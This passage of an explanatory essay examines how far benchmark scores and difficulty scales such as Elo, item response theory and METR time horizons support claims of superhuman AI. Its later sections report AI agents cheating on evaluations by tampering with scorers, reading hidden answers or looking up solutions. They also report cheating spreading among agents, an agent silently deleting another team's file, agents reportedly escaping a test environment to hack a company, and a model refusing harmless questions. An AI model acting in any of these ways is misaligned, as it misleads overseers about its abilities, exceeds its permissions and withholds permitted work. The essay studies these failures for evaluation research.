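where *H*(*Y*) is the total uncertainty about the right output *Y*, and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is how much of that uncertainty the input *X* removes. Suppose a patient has one of four equally likely diseases, which is two bits of uncertainty, and a scan rules out two of them. The scan has removed one bit, so the ceiling is one half.

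The gap between the ceiling *R*\* and a perfect 1 has two parts, 1 − *R*\* = δᵣ + δᵤ. More information could remove δᵣ, as a biopsy might for this patient. The other part, δᵤ, is irreducible because it comes from matters of taste or culture that have no fixed answer. Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable if both parts are zero, as with formal proofs and arithmetic. It is ideally verifiable if δᵤ is zero but δᵣ is not, as with medical diagnosis, and unverifiable if δᵤ is above zero, as with creative writing and open-ended advice.

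This scheme classifies what determines the right answer, not whether anyone can check it. The rules of chess fix the best move in every position, so choosing a move would count as fully verifiable, yet nobody can compute the best move for most positions. A diagnosis counts as ideally verifiable because more tests could settle it, but doctors who see nothing on the scan have no reason to order them. We can therefore use the scheme to establish that a superhuman answer exists, but not that we would recognise one.

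Majumdar also looked at the best scores on existing benchmarks. On mathematics benchmarks where the top systems score about the same, the best scores are all nearly perfect. On most writing benchmarks, the top systems also score about the same, but well below the maximum. He takes this as a sign that writing quality is partly and irreducibly subjective. However, a judge that cannot tell good writing from excellent writing could also produce this pattern.

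Liang's grid has two axes. Novelty is the share of a task's decisions for which the AI can't predict what the person wants, and verifiability is how far a machine can check the result.

| | Easy to check automatically | Hard to check automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Simple bug fixes | Standard reports |
| Novel | A new algorithm with a set of tests | Frontier research, product strategy |

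Liang asks how much human effort the work requires. In one of his illustrations, a task in which 80% of decisions are novel takes 0.87 units of human effort per decision if no automatic check exists and 0.18 if a complete one does. These figures follow from parameters he chose and are not measurements. The grid is useful for superhuman claims because it shows that novelty and checkability are separate. A disproof of a famous conjecture can be extremely novel and still easy to check. But the verifiability axis measures how far checking is automated, not how strong the evidence is. Counting car crashes would score low because it takes a lot of human labour, although 271 million miles of driving is better evidence than most automatic tests provide.

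A similar problem affects the classification in *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026), which groups domains by how their benchmarks verify answers. For example, programming answers are checked by running the code, and answers to GPQA's science questions are checked against a stored answer. Comparing with a stored answer is quick and exact, but it is only as reliable as the people who wrote the stored answers.

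Finnveden contrasts "understanding", which includes forecasting, policy, geopolitical strategy and philosophy, with "building", which includes coding, AI research, biological research and robotics. He says building typically has better feedback from experience, allows more precise mathematical models, divides more easily into specialised parts, and is less political, though all four differences have exceptions. Some of these exceptions matter for checking. A forecast about next month will get a clear answer next month, while a new drug may need years of trials, even though forecasting counts as understanding and biological research as building. The contrast is therefore a better guide to where AI is likely to improve quickly than to which individual claims people can verify.

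### Fields that mix several kinds of check

"Superhuman at mathematics" covers both tasks that software can check and tasks that people have to judge. Lean can check a proof, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Morrison's description of the four-dimensional conjecture as the last great problem of geometric topology is an expert judgment that other topologists can only agree or disagree with. Choosing a promising problem or a fruitful definition also takes judgment, though it may later become clear how much other work came out of the choice.

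The record elliptic curves all came from a technique that Elkies pioneered in 2006, which finds curves of high rank by slicing a particular geometric surface. Andrej Dujella, a mathematician at the University of Zagreb, told Quanta Magazine that AI is a real participant in the search but that a human constructed the object that makes the records possible. Samuel Li, an engineer and amateur number theorist, has since found several other useful surfaces. The rank of a new curve measures the result of the whole effort, including Elkies's idea, so it can't show how good an AI system is at coming up with such ideas.

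Legal claims also vary in how they can be checked. Anyone can look up whether a cited case exists, and a prediction about a ruling can be checked once the court rules. An experiment can test whether a new bail rule reduces crime, but people have only one another's opinions on whether the rule is just. A system could therefore be measurably superhuman at predicting rulings without anyone being able to tell whether it would be a better judge than a human.

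A task can also move from one kind of check to another. At the International Mathematical Olympiad, contestants write their proofs in ordinary language, and two judges mark each solution using a detailed marking scheme, which they extend when contestants take unexpected approaches. This works well because the problems are not too hard for the judges. They could not mark a proof that none of them could follow, but its author could translate it into Lean so that a computer could check it instead.

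### Why a solved problem gives no success rate

Epoch AI's benchmark *FrontierMath: Open Problems* consists of unsolved research problems, each with a program that its contributor wrote to verify proposed solutions. A problem must be unsolved and interesting, and a program must be able to check its solution. Burnham, who reviews every problem, admits that these requirements are somewhat unnatural. Finding problems that meet them all is the bottleneck.

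A solution to an open mathematical problem needs no interpretation. The score on an ordinary exam question matters only for what it suggests about other questions, but some mathematician wants the answer to each open problem, so Burnham says that no generalisation is required. Scoring also does not rely on an answer key that could be wrong, though the verification program must be correct. The human baseline is zero because no person has solved the problem.

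That baseline needs care, since a problem may stay open because few people have worked on it or because they looked in the wrong place. Many of those who tried to explain the ECDSA seeds were guided by a mistaken recollection of joke phrases. Solving the puzzle showed that Claude could do something people had not managed, but not how much better Claude is than a cryptographer who had thought of trying the clock.

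A solved problem also doesn't show how many others the system failed to solve. Suppose a system can solve one open problem in a thousand. If its developers try it on 3,000 problems, they have a 95% chance of at least one success. A system that can solve half of all open problems has only a 75% chance of at least one success if its developers try it on two. Outsiders might see only one announced solution in either case. To tell the two systems apart, we need to know how many problems the developers tried and how they chose them.

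For the best-known results, it is hard to work out how often AI systems succeed at research. The search for elliptic curves found three of rank at least 32 out of 10 billion billion, but that ratio measures how rare the curves are, not how often an AI system succeeds. After the curves of rank 30 and 31 appeared, Lewis Combes, who helped find one of the three, half-expected a new record every week. The records stopped at 32, and he saw no sign that anyone had a method for reaching arbitrarily high ranks.

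A fixed list of problems, chosen before anyone runs the system, would let us calculate what share of them it solves. A short list would still give only a rough estimate. If a system solved all five problems drawn at random from a larger collection, we could be 95% confident only that it would solve more than about 55% of that collection. The result would apply only to problems whose solutions a program can verify, because the list contains no others.

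Low success rates matter much less where answers are easy to check. A system that is right once in a thousand attempts can be extremely valuable in mathematics, because a computer can discard the 999 failures and keep the proof. The same success rate would be useless for medical treatment, because a doctor given a thousand treatment plans, one of them better than any specialist could devise, would have no way to tell which one it was.

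## How benchmark scores carry over to real work

Computer code is the best place to study how benchmark scores carry over to real work, because automatic tests and working developers can judge the same piece of work. Much of the 2026 evidence concerns one benchmark, which Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes as 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. An AI system gets a problem report and the project's code from before the fix. It then edits the code, and succeeds if the edited code passes a set of tests that the system never sees.

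A test like this differs from a programmer's job in at least five ways, most of which can either raise or lower the score.

| Feature of the test | Makes the score too high when | Makes the score too low when |
|---|---|---|
| Selected tasks | Test-makers drop messy or unclear tasks | They keep mainly tasks that models fail |
| Complete instructions | The prompt states things a worker would have to find out | The grader demands something the prompt left out |
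| Automatic grading | The grader misses bad work | The grader rejects good work done differently |
| Repeated attempts | One success in several tries is enough | The system gets one try and no feedback |
| No consequences | A disastrous mistake costs no more than a harmless one | Stopping to ask a question earns nothing |

Task selection alone can change a score substantially. For SWE-bench Verified, experts reviewed 1,699 problems to find 500 with adequate descriptions and fair tests, but working programmers also get unclear tasks. FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from the company Cognition, favours difficult tasks instead. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50.

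Benchmark instructions can also specify details that few customers or managers would provide, which leaves the AI less to work out. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a task from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, that asks for a faster version of a software library. The prompt lists the features that the system can leave out, describes how the hidden grader will check the answers, and gives the required speed-up (at least 5,000 times).

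The lack of consequences matters most when a grader checks only whether the system reached its goal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an AI agent tasked with freeing up space in file storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion, but a grader that measured only free space would have given it full marks.

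### Code that passes the tests but would not be merged

In March 2026 METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, published a study of how working developers would judge code that passes SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, or "merges". Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, all projects in the benchmark. They reviewed 296 AI-written changes, which addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Five models wrote these changes, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written a change.

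METR assumed the maintainers would reject any change that failed the automatic tests. It checked this assumption on 31 failing changes for 27 problems and found only one problem where a valid solution had failed the tests.

Maintainers also disagree with one another and with their own past decisions. METR measured this by giving them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and they accepted only 68%. The automatic grader accepts all 47 because its tests came with those changes. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets a corrected rate of 50%.

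Merge rates averaged about 35 percentage points below the automatic scores before this correction and 24 points below after it (standard error 2.7). Even with the correction, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

Dividing by 0.68 is correct only if the maintainers were as likely to reject a good AI change as a good human one, and never accepted a bad change. If they sometimes accepted bad changes, the corrected rates are too high. If they recognised some of the old human changes and accepted them for that reason, the 68% is too high and the corrected rates are too low. Correcting either error seems unlikely to remove the 24-point gap.

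The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some changes did not fix the problem or contained bugs, some broke other parts of the program, and some worked but were badly written, for instance because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also judged more of its passing changes functionally wrong. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in how well its code was written, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models in this respect.

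Even when nearly finished work counted as a success, the models scored roughly half of what the automatic grader gave them. METR asked the maintainers how far each change had got towards being mergeable, and this looser measure accepted any change rated at 80% or more. Of the human changes, 85% met that bar.

METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer whose code is rejected reads the comments and tries again. Better prompting might also have fixed many of the complaints about style. The review was lenient in one respect, because METR told the maintainers to ignore the usual requirement that a change include tests. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that projects normally run on new code.

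It is unclear whether the gap between automatic scores and merge rates is growing. Merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly, but the standard error was 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend. All five models are now more than a year old, so the size of the gap for current models is also unknown.

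### Faulty tests and leaked solutions

METR found almost no good code among the changes that failed, but it looked at only 31 of them. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

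In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests would run only if the new code contained a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. For example, one description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

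The 59.4% applies only to the problems that were hard for o3. It comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the full benchmark. If the rest are sound, a system that solved every problem correctly but could not guess the hidden requirements would score about 84%. The best reported score at the time was 80.9%.

Prior exposure to the problems had probably also raised that score. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added six points to its score. In one of them, the tests required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had introduced the setting. The projects and their fixes are public, so they were probably in the model's training data.

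OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to check what they had memorized. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the original code word for word. OpenAI also found signs that models were more likely to succeed on problems they had seen, because they had the information needed to pass the faulty tests. The company stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a newer one, SWE-Bench Pro.

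OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro. Its paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by researchers identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. Many of the faults were familiar, but some tests were lax enough to pass incomplete solutions. The engineers named lax tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks.

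The best models' pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks are sound, the models must be passing broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of these passes will come from luck or reasonable guesses at unstated requirements, and others from incomplete work that lax tests accept. The total score doesn't separate these passes from real solutions, so we can't correct it by adding or subtracting a fixed number of points.

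### Grading code the way a maintainer would

FrontierCode tries to build the maintainer's judgement into the grading. More than 20 experienced open-source developers wrote tasks from projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. They decided which faults would make them refuse a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero, and other solutions get a weighted score that also counts qualities such as readability. Each developer also had to test the grading by writing a lazy solution that might wrongly pass and a valid but unusual one that might wrongly fail.

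Lu and colleagues give an example of what ordinary tests miss. The task was to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The output is identical, but if someone later edits the function to send warnings elsewhere, everything after the first line of a long warning will still go to the old place. The maintainer treated this as a reason to reject the model's code.

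The second version, released in October 2026, puts more weight on requirements that a developer should work out without being told. For example, if the prompt reports a bug that also exists in a similar place nearby, the system should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the first version. Other models lost more. Grok 4.7 fell from 47.6% to 28.6%, which widened the gap between the two from 7 points to 17. The tasks also changed, so the comparison can't show how much of this came from incomplete instructions. In November, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, from Anthropic, reported a new best score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

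This score is not a merge rate, because a solution that meets every hard requirement can still score less than 100%. The share of solutions that meet them all must therefore be at least 49.1% and is probably higher. The score also doesn't show that the model is below human level, which would require a human baseline on the same tasks. A human score near 100% seems unlikely, since METR's maintainers accepted only 68% of changes that people had already merged. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it is not a neutral judge of how much work remains for such products.

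### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Benchmarks differ in how they count repeated attempts, and this can affect scores more than the difference between two models does. If a system succeeds with probability *p* each time and its attempts are independent, it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and every time with probability *p*^*k*. For *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 4, these are 94% and 6%. The first number is more useful to a mathematician with a proof checker, and the second to a company that wants to leave a system running unattended.

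Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, measured both on questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers wrote 136 groups of four similar questions and ran each question six times on 18 models. Their strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four questions correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. If a model answers a question correctly *c* times out of six, the chance that four runs drawn from those six are all correct is C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4). The group's score is the product of these chances for its four questions, so one wrong answer among the group's 24 lowers the score from 1 to one third.

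The third column below shows the one-try score raised to the 16th power, which is what the strict score would be if a model's mistakes fell at random across all questions and runs.

| Model | One try | All 16, if mistakes were random | All 16, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 65% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 59% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 59% | 83.4% |
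| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96 to 98% on one try but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. That average is higher than it would be if their mistakes were random, because they tended to fail the same questions repeatedly. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed in all six runs, and the other half from questions that it sometimes got right. An employer can identify the tasks a model always fails and give them to someone else, but occasional failures are harder to plan for because a model may fail a task it did correctly the day before.

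A small gap between models on one try can become a large one when they must succeed consistently. Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on one try (second column) and by 29.4 points when consistency is required (last column). It also trails GPT-6 Astra by 20 points in the last column, although it beat that model on FrontierCode 2.0. Part of its deficit comes from refusing to answer harmless questions, which lowered its score by about four points.

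These figures don't measure how reliable the models are on ordinary tasks. The benchmark includes only questions that at least one of the models used to develop it got wrong, so the scores are lower than they would be on a random set of easy questions. The comparison with people is also biased, because Kelly and colleagues had four people try the main question in each group and kept the group only if at least three got it right. On the remaining questions, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, less often than any of the top five models. Nobody measured whether people would be right 16 times out of 16. If their errors were independent, a person with that accuracy would get four out of four such questions right only 68% of the time.

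However, people and models make different kinds of mistakes. People did worst on logic and arithmetic, while 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Questions that all four people solved were no easier for the models than questions that one person missed. A manager would therefore not avoid a model's failures by giving it only tasks that seem easy.

### How cheating raises a score

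A system can also pass a test without doing the task, which raises any score that counts every pass. In Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives further results, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

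Cheating at these rates could give two equally able agents very different benchmark scores. Suppose each can honestly solve 40% of the tasks, and on the other 60% one cheats at the lowest of these rates and the other at the highest. If the grader never notices, the first scores 40.5% and the second 77.7%. Real benchmarks will show smaller effects, because many offer fewer chances to cheat and some attempts fail. Gray Swan measured behaviour in its own scenarios, so its rates can't be subtracted from a model's score on another test.

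In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured how much cheating inflates scores by auditing every run of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Each task was to break into a simulated system and find a hidden piece of text. The models passed 41.5% of the time on average, but only 26.1% of the time without cheating. Some looked up published solutions, and others read the hidden text from the test's own files. The 26.1% figure may slightly understate the models' ability, since a model that looked up the answer might have found it anyway. When Kouremetis gave the models his strictest warning against cheating, the share of runs with cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

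Estimates of how often agents cheat vary enormously. Kouremetis notes that the US standards agency NIST found cheating in only 0.3% of the records it examined from a similar benchmark. NIST warned that its method could miss cases. It uses the term "solution contamination" for cases in which an agent solves a task with information it would not have in the realistic setting that the test imitates. An agent that finds the answer online shows that it can search, which is useful at work, but a company whose systems are under attack can't look up the solution. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, reports cheating in all of its capability evaluations in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. All five models that it tested for cheating on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried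 to cheat*. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in search of answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

A test of one agent working alone may also underestimate how much agents cheat when they work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. When told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated before seeing any teammate's work. Of those who saw a teammate's cheating being accepted, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

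### When scores understate what a system can do

Some of this evidence may understate how useful AI is in real work. A change that METR's maintainers rejected may need only five minutes of editing, and a solution that scores zero on FrontierCode may still save a developer most of a day's work.

Test settings can also lower a model's score. Many current models have a setting that controls how much they reason before answering. In *Humanity's First Exam*, increasing it raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score from 35.3% to 67.6% on the strict measure. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning and 44.7% at its highest setting. The models could not run code or use other tools, though a business that needed reliable arithmetic would provide them.

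If a poor setup makes a model's score too low, the score can still safely support a claim that the model is superhuman. A model that beats the best experts when only the model is handicapped would beat them by more on a fair test. But it is risky to assume that opposite errors cancel out, for example when faulty tests lower a score and leaked solutions raise it.

### Whole projects and human users

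Paid work often differs from a benchmark in what counts as finished. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes how some real assignments stay open after delivery, because other people must approve the work or later events require someone to revise it. Some also require the system to discover which files, rules and people matter. SWE-bench has little work that stays open after delivery, since a task ends once the tests have run.

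The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), an early attempt to test AI on complete assignments, consists of 240 projects from 23 kinds of digital freelance work, each with a demonstrated market value. In October 2025 the best AI agents could automate less than 3% of them, while the best scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified were about 75% in the second half of that year. Most of the projects were not programming, so the two figures do not measure the same ability, and newer models would need a new test. But anyone who had used the coding score to predict how much freelance work AI could take over would have greatly overestimated it.

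Another question is whether a model's knowledge carries over to what people can do with its help. METR reported in 2025 that AI tools slowed down experienced open-source developers, at a time when the best models could complete 40 to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. In biology, leading models outperform experts on written tests of laboratory planning and troubleshooting, which raised fears that they could help beginners do dangerous work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little laboratory experience.

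The researchers randomly gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other 76 access to the internet alone. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to ask for. Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished the three core tasks.

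So few participants finished that this result can't rule out a real effect. The data are compatible with anything from AI access cutting the success rate to a quarter to multiplying it by 2.6. The AI group did better on other measures. Its members succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of statistical significance), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis of all the tasks, which the researchers added after seeing the results, estimated that AI access multiplied the success rate by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

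The participants' conversation records help explain why expert-level test scores did not lead to expert-level help. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. For the cloning task, which required specific DNA fragments and chemicals, the models often named the wrong ones, and the beginners using them requested the right materials no more often than the internet group did. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. A written benchmark can measure a model's knowledge of a procedure, but the participants also had to ask the right question, notice when an answer was wrong and carry out the steps by hand.

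## Extending a difficulty scale past the tasks people have done

Researchers can avoid saturation by placing systems on a difficulty scale and adding harder tasks or stronger opponents. Such a scale can give scores far above human level. Whether those scores mean the same thing as lower scores depends on what connects the hard tasks to the easy ones.

### What an Elo rating leaves out

Under the Elo formula, a 400-point lead over an opponent means only that the player's expected score is about 91%, counting a draw as half a win. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction, and no rating stands for perfect play. If the best noughts and crosses player at a school leads the second best by 400 points, that player may already play perfectly, because the game is simple enough to learn completely. A pupil with the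 same lead at chess is certainly still a long way from perfect play.

A match against a perfect player would show how much better the best chess engine could get. If the perfect player scored 75%, it would be about 190 Elo points ahead of the engine, and if it scored 99%, about 800. Nobody can hold this match, because computers have solved chess only for positions with a few pieces. Elo ratings therefore show that engines are ahead of people, but not how close they are to perfect play.

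### One ability for every task

Item response theory, which testing companies use to compare pupils who answered different questions, puts a task in the opponent's place. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, a system with ability *a* passes a task of difficulty *b* with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b*))).

The chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 88% when ability is two units higher, and 12% when it is two units lower. This is the Elo formula in different units, with 400 Elo points equal to about 2.3 units on this scale.

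The method estimates abilities and difficulties together from the record of passes and failures. No person has to attempt the tasks or rate their difficulty, so the scale can continue past human level. But somebody still has to know which answers were right, and each task needs some systems that pass it and some that fail. If every system fails a task, it could be slightly too hard for them or impossible, and the difficulty that best fits the data is infinite. The best-fitting ability of a system that passes every task is also infinite.

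The Rasch model also assumes that one ability governs every task, so a more able system has the better chance on all of them. But Claude Opus 5.5 beat GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0 and trailed it on Humanity's First Exam, which one ability score per model can't explain. Extrapolation makes the problem worse if the hardest tasks require a skill that the easier ones barely tested. The predictions for those hard tasks are then based mostly on the skills that the easier tasks tested.

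### Indices that combine many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index applies item response theory to whole benchmarks. Each model gets one capability score, and each benchmark gets a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that the index can combine many benchmarks because it uses no outside unit, but that this also makes its numbers harder to interpret.

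Near the top of a logistic curve, small differences in score correspond to large differences in capability. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, one unit of capability separates a score of 50% from one of 73%, and also a score of 95% from one of 98%. A few errors in the answer key can therefore badly distort a capability estimate. Suppose a model answers 99.5% of questions correctly, but 2% of the answers in the key are wrong. The model scores about 97.5%, and unless the index allows for errors in the key, its estimated capability falls by 1.6 units, more than the distance from 50% to 73%.

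This affects claims about the speed of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic's rate of progress on the Epoch index had about doubled. Using the index to measure speed assumes that a point near the top represents as much progress as a point lower down.

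Some forecasters convert index scores into METR's time horizons for models that METR has not measured. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such estimates with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Real assignments are messier than METR's tasks, so the conversion may be accurate for METR's suite and still be a poor guide to office work.

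### Difficulty in human hours

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert, which gives its scale an external unit. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this is not how long the system itself works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete.

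METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to attempt it, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed, so 2 and 8 hours average to 4. These people have about five years of relevant experience but no prior knowledge of the project, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire or freelancer. It thinks an expert doing equivalent work in a familiar job would usually be faster.

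Each AI system attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. METR then fits the curve

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *p* is the chance of success, *t* the task's length, *h* the 50% horizon and β how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. This is the item-response formula with the logarithm of human time standing in for difficulty. With *h* = 12 hours and β = 0.6, a system succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 70 minutes and 20% of the time on tasks of about 120 hours.

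The formula gives an answer for 120 hours even if no one has tested a task that long. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, describes the curve as a convenient form, not a description of how a model's reasoning fails as tasks get harder. The resulting horizons depend on the human baseline, the kind of task and the attempts available for each model.

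The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it also cannot fit short and long tasks separately. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) points out that a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model improves on tasks near its 20% horizon. The extra successes on long tasks make the curve shallower, which lowers the predicted success rate on short ones.

### Where the tasks run out

Long tasks are expensive to write and even more expensive to give to people. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* suite, released in January 2026, had 228 tasks, of which 31 were at least eight hours long. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31, and no task was over 30 hours.

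Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, had an estimated 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The upper end of that interval is more than twice the length of the longest task. If a model passes many of the longest tasks in a suite, we can tell from the data that its horizon is long, but we can hardly tell 30 hours from 60. Cotra, who works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results on 8 May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

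In a March 2026 note, METR tested how much the choice of analysis affects the results. The table shows how several changes to the analysis affected the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6.

| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 12 hours |
| Count every attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Correct for random error in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Use only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
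| Use only private tasks and correct for random error | 5 hours 20 minutes |

In the second row, oddly, a better record produced a shorter horizon. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks. The logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability for a strong model, so fitting them makes the curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. With no tasks over 30 hours, there is little data at the long end to constrain the curve.

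METR doubts that leaked answers explain the drop on private tasks. Most of the drop came from excluding RE-Bench, five public machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and simple checks found no memorised information. If the successes are genuine, these few tasks added almost five hours to the model's horizon.

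All these figures lie within the published interval, though the last is barely inside it. METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of curve. The earlier change of suite supports this view, since the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% when METR went from 170 tasks to 228.

### A flat stretch in the scale

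METR's curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a flexible curve that could bend but never turn downwards, and used the same spline for all the systems.

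The fitted curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that took people 30 minutes was barely harder for AI than one that took 2 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore requires much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as tenfold jumps.

To check that the bend helped prediction, they left out about a fifth of the groups of related tasks at a time, fitted the curves to the rest, and predicted the omitted results. Both of their statistical models did better than a straight-line version on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, from around the time of GPT-4. The methods give nearly the same results for the strongest systems, so the flat stretch doesn't much change recent horizons.

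The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes is still a warning about longer tasks. It shows up in the data because the suite has many more short and medium tasks than long ones. Nobody could have seen a flat stretch between 100 and 1,000 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why longer tasks should follow the straight line, and a steep stretch is as possible as a flat one.

They also rescaled the ability scores from their item-response model to fit METR's chart, without first converting them into hours. The scores matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (*R*² = 0.996), and more closely than their own estimates in hours did. METR's chart may therefore be a good measure of ability at software tasks even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong. Nguyen and Fithian also cite studies which found that human time predicted AI success poorly in other fields, including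 video understanding and a broad range of paid work.

### Week-long tasks and estimated times

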